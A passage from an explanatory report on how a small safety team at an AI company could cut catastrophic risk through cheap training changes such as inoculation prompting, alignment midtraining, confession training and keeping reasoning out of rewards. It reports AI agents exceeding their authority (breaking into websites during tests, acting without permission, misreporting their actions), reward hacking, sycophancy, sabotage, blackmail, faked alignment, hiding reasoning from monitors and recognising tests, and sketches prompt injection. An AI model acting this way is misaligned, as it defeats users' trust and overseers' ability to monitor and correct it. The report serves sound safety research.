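| Outside rules | No | Only if they are already in force | Yes, if they cover the danger |
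| A recent accident | No | Yes, but attention may fade | Only if the accident resembles the danger |

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the typical banker would dismiss a risk manager's concern unless there was a historical example of it, according to a column from GARP (2024), a professional association for risk managers. Some bankers insisted that mortgage crises never caused national recessions. Better statistics might not have persuaded them. Kaplan and Mikes (2016) recounted criticism from the writer Nassim Taleb and others that almost all financial risk models failed to signal the crisis's huge losses.

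Banks now use scenario analysis to discuss events that have not happened. A regulator might ask what a bank would lose if house prices fell by a third, and the bank has to produce a number whether or not it expects such a fall. The ten could borrow this idea. They could ask whether the company's monitoring would detect its best model trying to copy its weights to an outside server, and then test it. Nobody has to believe that the model would try this, and an engineer can check the result. But scenario analysis became standard in banking only after a catastrophe, and with regulators insisting on it. A small team can run the exercise without that backing, but it can't make anyone act on the result.

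Accidents are the fastest way for a safety team to get attention, as OpenAI's shift of compute to safety after its security incidents suggests. The team can't predict when one will happen, but it can keep a proposal and budget ready for when executives ask what to do. Near misses get attention less reliably. Before Challenger, several shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Managers at an AI company could similarly come to accept a model's misbehavior because it did no harm. The team will have a stronger case if it agrees with line managers in advance, when no launch is at stake, on which test results would justify a delay.

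## Which safety work does an indifferent company want anyway?

Some safety work makes the product better. A line manager who would fight a new approval step may welcome a model that stops inventing facts. The ten employees can get this kind of work adopted easily, so it matters how much of it there is and how much it reduces the risk they care about.

The *alignment tax* is what a company gives up to make a model safe. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. In the best case, "No Tax", a system loses no performance when it is aligned, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. In the worst case, "Max Tax", it loses all of its performance. Some people argue that the tax can even be negative, because customers would rather pay for the aligned system.

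### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, to predict the next word of text from the internet, but customers wanted a program that did what they asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) treated this gap as a form of misalignment.

Their team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings, and used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

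The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 some worked examples to imitate. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights to those of the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

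Training the full-size InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones.

The feedback training at first made the model worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original pre-training. They warned that companies might not adopt a technique that made models much worse at other tasks.

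*The case for a negative alignment tax* generalises from results like these. It argues that the alignment properties of virtually all leading models have made them more capable, citing GPT-4 as far more useful than the raw model underneath it. One reader objected that this stretches the term "negative tax", because some techniques invented for alignment can also improve capabilities without having a negative tax overall.

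The objection seems right, because obeying the user is only part of safety. InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions, which improved the product because customers wanted that, but it was no better on two tests of social bias. When asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### Flattery

OpenAI still trained ChatGPT this way in 2025, but with many reward signals instead of one. That April, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the updated model, a version of GPT-4o, began praising almost any idea a user had and even supported delusions. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

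OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

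Before the launch, a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users' response and launched it. Customer demand was therefore a poor guide before the launch and became a good one only a few days later, when far more people had seen the results.

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the process. A small team at another company could prepare for a similar situation by keeping a test ready that an engineer can add to the launch checks in an afternoon.

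After the incident, OpenAI also promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. Embarrassment over flattery thus gave its staff grounds to stop a deceptive model. But OpenAI had many more than ten safety staff and enormous public attention, so a smaller or less visible developer might have reversed the update and changed nothing else.

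Sycophancy also matters for catastrophic risk when the company relies on the model's judgement. A model trained to please may tell a safety researcher that her experiment worked, or an executive that his launch plan is sound.

### Agents that cheat or overstep

Reward hacking annoys customers because a coding agent that tampers with the tests hands them a program that passes and still doesn't work. No company wants to sell that, so the ten will probably find allies for training methods that discourage reward hacking. It is also fairly directly connected to larger risks, since an agent that satisfies the check instead of doing the task could do the same when the task is safety research.

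Agents that exceed their instructions are a harder case, because customers like some of the traits that lead them to do so. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

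Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle is tiresome, while one that never asks will eventually do something its user would have forbidden. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Better scope control improves the product up to a point, but beyond that it makes the agent lazier, and a company has to decide where to stop.

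OpenAI made its decision after a summer in which hundreds of its agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and the Australian government and the United Nations found its agents getting into their websites. A company without that record might well have released the model. The decision is good evidence that a developer will make sacrifices for scope control after serious incidents, but weak evidence that it would do so before them.

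Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the fix was to keep the same underlying model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after the planned October launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI promoted the new model's documents as following users' directions more closely.

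Keeping agents within their authority may be the most valuable overlap between improving product quality and reducing catastrophic risk. An agent exceeds its authority when it emails a customer's clients without asking, and also when it copies its weights to an outside server or grants itself new permissions. The ten could build tests for the mundane cases with a product team and add the dangerous ones to the same test suite.

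### Malicious instructions

Companies also want models that resist people who try to misuse them. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model ignores its own rules. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Business customers care a lot about prompt injection, because a hidden instruction could make an agent that reads their email forward messages to a stranger.

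The usual remedy is for the company to attack the model before outsiders do. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it had retested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and used automated attackers to search for new ones. This testing reduces catastrophic risk most clearly in cases of misuse, such as a user seeking help with a weapon. It also helps protect the company's own agents, since an outsider could otherwise plant instructions in a web page and direct an agent that has access to model weights. However, it does little if the model's own aims are harmful.

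The monitoring system a company builds to catch jailbreaks may be more useful for safety than the jailbreak resistance itself. It needs logs, automatic filters and people to read the flagged cases, and the ten safety staff could use all of these to watch the company's internal agents. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* suggested safety measures that improve the main product by catching failures such as jailbreaks. Rohin Shah, otherwise sceptical of unobtrusive measures, thought delayed monitoring of internal use was feasible, especially if the team combined it with analyses the company would find useful.

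### What a safeguard may cost

An indifferent company's decision to keep a filter probably depends more on the filter's running costs than on how well it works. A common design is a *classifier*, a smaller model that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. It uses compute on every request, and it sometimes blocks a harmless one.

Suppose half of Anthropic's $8.95 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. A classifier that needed 20% as much compute as the model would have added about $895 million, while one that needed 1% would have added about $45 million. An executive who thinks misuse is mostly a public relations problem might accept the smaller figure but would be unlikely to accept the larger one.

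The team can get much of the expensive classifier's accuracy at a lower price by using both. If the 1% classifier reads everything and passes the most suspicious 5% to the 20% classifier, together they use 2% of the model's compute, which costs about $90 million. But an attack that the cheap classifier misses never reaches the expensive one. The team could instead read the model's internal activity, which the chips have already computed in producing the answer. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists efficient monitors of this kind, which help detect and interrupt forbidden behaviour in real time.

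False refusals are harder to overlook because customers complain about them. If a filter handles 100 million harmless requests a day, wrongly blocking one in 250 means 400,000 false refusals, while blocking one in 2,000 means 50,000. Developers can also apply stricter rules to fewer customers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users the company had flagged as potentially high risk, so most customers never encounter the stricter behavior.

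Judging by these numbers, a small team should propose making a filter cheaper and less irritating, which will win support from people who would reject a proposal to make it stricter. The savings can pay for wider coverage later. The team should measure how much the filter costs and how irritating it is before launch, because anyone who wants to remove it will measure both afterwards.

### Do better scores mean a safer model?

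If safety work pays for itself, a company can also present ordinary product improvement as safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean passing off general capability improvements as safety progress. They tested how easily existing safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, allow this.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the weighted combination of test results that best separated the models from one another, and for chat models it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then ranked 26 chat models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative figure means more capable models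 tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| What a higher safety score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
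| Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

On about half of the safety benchmarks tested, models' scores rose largely with their general capability. A company could therefore improve its results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a larger model. More capable models knew more about what is ethical, but they did not behave more ethically in a game.

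The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. *Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at about 96% across language models because it rewards both correct answers and good calibration. A measure of just the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated with accuracy at only 20%.

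This complicates the InstructGPT result, because its main evidence was human preference, which Ren and colleagues found to track capability closely. But more pre-training compute can't explain the gain, since InstructGPT beat a GPT-3 of the same size, and even a tiny version of InstructGPT beat the large GPT-3. Comparing methods on the same underlying model avoids much of the problem. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will keep doing this once a benchmark becomes popular, and recommend benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability.

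Their study covers only models available by mid-2024 and leaves out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden backdoors in models. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything important. The practical advice is still useful to a team of ten, which should leave problems that the next, larger model will probably solve and work on those that persist or get worse.

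Newer tests suggest that keeping models within authorised limits is also work an indifferent company wants. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's models through simulated cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.5 completed unsanctioned attacks on the supply chain of outside software in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the models may have suspected a simulation.

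OpenAI had reported the opposite trend from its own evaluations, in which GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, because the tests involved different tasks and conditions. An executive who wanted to launch would cite the company's result, so the ten should be wary of relying on a single score for scope.

### What customers can't notice

A scheming model would behave as well for customers as it does in tests, so it would be an excellent product and nobody would complain about it. Every overlap described above depends on complaints, so none of them covers scheming.

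Fixing a visible fault can make this worse. Rewarding GPT-6.1's successor for reporting its actions correctly might teach it to be honest in general, or only about the kinds of action that the training checks. The two outcomes look the same until the model meets an unfamiliar situation. Finding the root cause therefore matters more than improving the score, but an indifferent company is likely to skip that work once the complaints stop.

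A model can also behave better while becoming harder to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI called the model its most aligned, but that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than before. Customers don't pay for monitorability, so if a training change makes answers faster and reasoning harder to follow, the product team will notice only the faster answers, and someone on the safety team has to measure the loss of monitorability.

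Another objection is that this work helps a careless company move faster. InstructGPT's feedback training made models more useful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size did, and a more useful model brings in revenue that pays for the next one. How strong the objection is depends on what would have happened without the safety staff. If the product team would have fixed the fault within a few months anyway, the ten safety staff have added little speed, but also little safety.

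Safety staff's time is therefore best spent on work they would do differently from the product team. Product engineers will stop a coding agent from deleting customers' files, because customers notice. They are much less likely to check whether the same agent, working overnight on the company's own systems, turns off the logging of its actions.

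## Which cheap changes to training make a model safer?

Product teams will fix the faults that customers notice. To change how a model behaves when nobody is checking, the ten safety staff have to influence its training, which other people control.

### Where a small team can intervene

Pre-training is the hardest stage to influence because the company does it once for each model, at enormous expense, and a mistake can delay the work by weeks. Many developers then add *midtraining*, a shorter stage on selected documents. Next comes *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks that a grader scores. Developers call each task, together with its tools and grader, an *environment*.

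Staff revise the later stages of training far more often than pre-training, so changes there are easier to propose and undo. A small team could add a sentence to the prompts in some environments, contribute documents to midtraining, run a short training stage of its own, or check what the graders can read. Each change needs someone's consent once, but none slows down an engineer's daily work.

### Giving the model permission to cheat

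A model that learns to misbehave in one narrow way, such as reward hacking, sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this at Anthropic, using coding environments where a model could cheat, taken from the company's own reinforcement learning. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, as Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tried.

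This remedy is called *inoculation prompting*. The developer identifies a behaviour that training might teach by accident, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits that behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. If the model cheats against its instructions, training strengthens whatever tendencies lead it to defy people, whereas a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions.

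Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. In three other experiments, training on narrow data made the model broadly malicious, and adding a single instruction during training that called it a "malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of this effect.

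Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model could still learn useful skills this way. They trained a small model only on coding solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

The method takes almost no compute, and the team can choose the wording without many training runs. Instructions that made the original model misbehave more tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues checked. The ten could therefore screen fifty wordings on the existing model and train with only the best two or three. They would still have to test those, because tiny differences in wording matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct"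 reduced flattery, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" worked much less well.

The two 2025 papers used supervised fine-tuning, but reward hacking in a company's models mostly comes from reinforcement learning, where the results of inoculation are less consistent. Jose and Stastny gave Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time and became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in fictional scenarios. The inoculated models behaved about as well in these scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested.

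Inoculation may also leave the cheating in place. In Anthropic's study, the inoculated models went on cheating in training but did not become misaligned more broadly. Tests of whether the cheating stops once the instruction is removed have had mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated on 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the prompt, compared with about 50% for an untreated model. The method mainly keeps cheating from leading to broader misalignment, so the ten shouldn't promise a product manager that it will make the coding agent honest about its tests.

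More worryingly, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models can look fine in ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the one from training. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction gave malicious answers when a new instruction merely called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Even an instruction that meant the opposite of the training one could set off bad behaviour.

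Reinforcement learning may be less prone to this problem because the model trains on its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when shown the exact training instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. It gave none when shown similar or opposite instructions. But training on its own answers did not help one of the other models they tried. The problem matters inside an AI company because a hurried engineer could easily tell a coding agent that he only cares about passing the tests, which is close to what an inoculation prompt might say.

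One solution is to use an inoculation prompt that nobody can type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) taught a model a new word that meant the bad behaviour, used that word as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it from the model's vocabulary before deployment. In one experiment on reckless sports advice, a model inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when the English instruction was typed in, compared with 0.1% for a model inoculated with the new word. The method failed on flattery and harassment, and in some models an attacker who had the weights could partly recover the behaviour. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of removing it. It also requires a change to the software that serves the model, so the ten would need another team's agreement.

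Inoculation prompting has better evidence of real use than most cheap methods. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. A company that gives safety low priority could copy a technique that a competitor already uses to train its main product.

### Changing what the model reads about AI

Language models learn from internet text, which includes many stories about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. A model trained on these stories may learn to expect AI assistants to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small models, with 6.9 billion weights each, on the same general text but different material about AI.

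Language models wrote millions of documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in the documents added to one version of the training data and badly in those added to another. The documents made up about 1% of the text. Another model was trained without them, on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the corpus.

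The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
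| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It is also easier for a small team to request, because filtering requires the pre-training team to discard and replace a noticeable part of its data. The safety advantage remained after fine-tuning. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

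The team does not have to wait for the next pre-training run either. Tice and colleagues tried adding the documents only at the end, in one billion extra tokens (pieces of words), half of them from the new documents. The finished model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents had been included throughout.

Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of Nvidia chip. A team with 1,500 chips of that speed could repeat one in about 13 hours, so even the smallest budget considered earlier would be enough for this kind of experiment. Applying the late version to the company's main model would take more computing time. The extra billion tokens came to about 0.2% of the text the small models had already read. If the same share were necessary for a model that took 50,000 chips 60 days to pre-train, the extra training would occupy the team's 1,500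 chips for nearly four days. The ten would have to persuade someone to delay the next stage of training or lend them more chips.

Colleagues might object that the added documents make a model less capable. On seven standard tests, the models with the added documents averaged 45% to 47%, against 49% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but the models that received the documents late fell from 53% to 47% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. A product team would probably reject a loss that large in a leading model. The loss may come partly from disturbing a data mixture that its designers had tuned for such tests, and it may shrink with practice, but the ten should measure it before anyone else does.

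Larger studies have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the method on a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. Documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. This suggests that science fiction about bad AI may do less lasting harm, but also that the benefits of good examples could fade.

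*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests when alignment midtraining fails. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping dispatcher that follows a fair-trade charter. Then they fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, to favour money over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still praised the charter in conversation.

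That result is a serious problem for the ten, because reinforcement learning at a company in a hurry will surely reward the profitable shortcut more than 2% of the time. In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues found that the charter had much less influence when they trained by reinforcement instead of examples. They caution that companies' private methods may differ from theirs.

Jose and Stastny tried to combine midtraining with inoculation, so that nobody would have to change the prompts later. They gave their model about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weak tests. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the untreated model, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on their combined scale across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36. They suspect that documents can teach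 a model a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that a different midtraining design cut misaligned answers outside the training topic from 41% to 17%, but that experiment used fine-tuning on risky advice, not reinforcement learning.

The strongest evidence in favour comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which reported that training on documents about Claude's guidelines, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment even on tests that looked nothing like them. It also found that examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and that the best results came from teaching Claude to explain its reasons. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models with identical later training could adopt different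 values because they had first been trained on documents about different rules. The ten could start from a document their company already has, such as a published policy on how its models should behave, since nobody is likely to object to a model that understands company policy better.

### Teaching models to admit misconduct

OpenAI tried a more direct approach in 2025, when it trained models to report their own misconduct. After the model finishes a task, the developer asks it for a separate account of whether it followed its instructions, and rewards that account only for accuracy. Admitting to a shortcut must not lower the task score, or the model would learn to hide its shortcuts. For example, an agent that deleted a failing test would keep its task score and earn a further reward for reporting the deletion.

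Training a model to report its own shortcuts does not stop it from taking them, but it makes them easier to find. Reviewers could start with the tasks in which the model admits to something. However, the grader has to know what the model did in order to score its reports during training. If the grader can recognise deleted tests but not subtly weakened ones, the model may learn to confess only to what the grader can catch. Ordinary lapses are also easier to uncover this way than deliberate scheming, because a scheming model has a reason to lie in its report as well as in the task.

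In a second experiment that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave models a written rule against covert action and trained them to reason from it before they acted. The hope is that a model trained to check whether it is hiding something will also do so in situations the training examples don't cover. Anthropic's finding that explanations work better than demonstrations lends some support to this idea, as does *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). In that study, OpenAI researchers rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered.

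A model can also follow the rule for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model trained never to act covertly could learn to avoid covert action only where a grader is likely to be watching.

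Both methods take many more training runs than inoculation does, and they need the cooperation of the post-training team. A group of ten could build a small version on its own chips, but the company would have to repeat the work for every new model. Of the two, the company would probably adopt training in honest reporting more readily, because customers want agents that accurately report what they have done.

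### Keeping the model's reasoning out of its score

A model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour before it happens. For example, a model might write that the real problem is too hard and that it will edit the test file instead. If the grader penalises such sentences, the model may learn to drop the plan, or it may learn only to stop writing it down. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against a monitor produced honesty in some cases and hidden misbehaviour in others.

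The precaution is to have the software remove the reasoning from each attempt before passing the answer to the grader, as in Anthropic's study of reward hacking. This takes no compute and perhaps a day's work, but everyone who writes graders must agree to it, and one carelessly written grader among thousands can undo it. A programme that searches every environment for graders with access to the reasoning would suit a small team well, because it bothers only the people who have made a mistake.

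OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning. It concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on their monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reader judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The damage was probably small, but OpenAI had to do a substantial investigation to establish even that.

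Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and a habit it learns in one can spread to the other. Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's safety overview of the model lists monitoring its reasoning as a remaining challenge. OpenAI has also studied how both training and model design affect monitorability, so a badly written grader may not be the cause. Researchers who campaigned on the issue wanted companies to deliberately protect monitorability before it disappeared.

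The ten can measure how the next model's design affects monitorability, even though they can't choose the design. They could collect a few hundred tasks on which models are known to cheat, ask a weaker model to spot the cheating from the written reasoning alone, and repeat the test on every new version. If the weaker model caught 90% of the cheating last spring and catches 60% now, a manager can weigh that drop against the gain in speed.

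### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods for a company like the one in the scenario. The entries on staff time and consent are estimates. All the methods would take less work once another company had published its tools.

| Method | Compute | Staff time | Who must agree | Evidence at production scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompts | Almost none | A few weeks to test wordings | Owners of the environments | Good: Anthropic has used them on leading models |
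| Documents about well-behaved AI | Low if added late | One to three months | Those in charge of training data and the schedule | Mixed: Anthropic reports gains, but effects faded in OpenAI's trial |
| Filtering text about AI | Low, but it needs a new pre-training run | Several months | The pre-training team | None: Tice and colleagues tested only small models |
| Admitting misconduct, or reasoning from a rule | Moderate | Several months, repeated for each model | The post-training team | Some, mostly from companies' own tests |
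| Keeping reasoning out of the reward | None | Days, then regular checks | Everyone who writes graders | Partial: OpenAI's accident shows that lapses occur |

A team with little influence should probably start with the check on graders and with inoculation, since neither needs a share of the company's compute. Documents about AI behaviour are a reasonable next step, but their effect has to last through the company's own reinforcement learning, so the team should test that on a small model first.

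### What the tests cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI has acknowledged that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests, citing research on its own o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a typical test, researchers invent a company, give the model a secret about an executive and tell it that it will be shut down at five o'clock. Real office emails rarely contain anything like this, and a model that has read about such tests may well recognise one.

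Some of the methods above could make this worse. Documents in which AIs refuse to blackmail their creators may improve a model's character, but they also teach it what a blackmail test looks like. Tice and colleagues raise a related concern that detailed discussions of how developers monitor written reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. They suggest that developers might filter out such text even if they keep most of the rest.

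A model can pass safety tests and still misbehave elsewhere, even if it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and insecure code. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked it to format its answer like Python code, it did so 25% of the time. The model had learned to misbehave when prompts resembled the insecure code in its training, and the standard questions did not resemble that code.

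Training on the tests themselves can improve a model's scores without making it safer elsewhere. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail in that test but did not improve results on a separate assessment left out of training. Asking the model about its values isn't a reliable way to check whether it is safer either, since the models in both the charter experiment and the reward-hacking experiment kept endorsing ideas that no longer guided their behavior.

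The ten can reduce these problems without much money by keeping some tests out of training and writing others that imitate the company's everyday work, including the untidy prompts engineers write. They can also compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in the logs of internal use. If the coding agent never touches the logging settings in 5,000 tests but does so 12 times in a month of ordinary work, the tests have missed something. OpenAI has studied such gaps between tests and real use, and Højmark and colleagues use synthetic documents to give a model contrasting beliefs, which helps reveal whether it is pursuing reward. These methods reduce the uncertainty about whether a model is putting on an act, but they don't remove it.

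### Auditing, rewinding and trying again

If no single method or test is reliable, a company can use several together and expect some to fail. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this strategy for the first AI systems that match human experts. The developer trains a model as well as it can and audits it at several points with many methods in parallel. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, staff look for the cause in the training data and records, go back to an earlier stage, change the training and try again. Monitoring continues after release, and staff look for the cause again if there is a serious warning.

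The proposal assumes that developers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a training run will succeed, but that they can probably detect a dangerous failure. It also assumes that existing methods can produce an aligned model under good conditions. In a small example from its own work, Anthropic reports that it caught partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks, then adjusted the training, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

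A passing audit is weaker evidence that a model is aligned when training goes wrong more often. Suppose the audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If one training attempt in ten produces a misaligned model, only about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If nine in ten do, the figure is 47%. A developer won't know in advance how often its training goes wrong, but the number of failed attempts is a clue. In the first case 91% of attempts pass, and in the second only 19% do, so a team whose models have already failed four or five times has good reason to distrust the one that passes.

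Repetition also makes the audits less reliable. Each time staff change the training until a warning disappears, they may be selecting for a model that avoids the warning rather than a safe one. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the safeguards Anthropic proposes could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three safeguards, and bad luck, a handful of repetitions could let a misaligned model through.

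Ten people could maintain about two or three safeguards. They also can't order the company to discard an expensive training run, and the proposal says that it works only if competitors and governments leave developers enough time. The ten should therefore audit early, when going back means losing hours of training instead of weeks, and propose a specific change that someone can make the same day, such as an inoculation prompt for the environment that taught the model to cheat. AI agents may help find such changes, although Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that nobody has yet checked whether the improvements survive extensive later training.

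The ten safety staff should also hold one good test in reserve and never use it to choose between versions of the training. If the model passes every other test but fails that one, they will learn, while the company can still delay the launch, that the earlier passes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

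## How far can AI research assistants multiply a small team?

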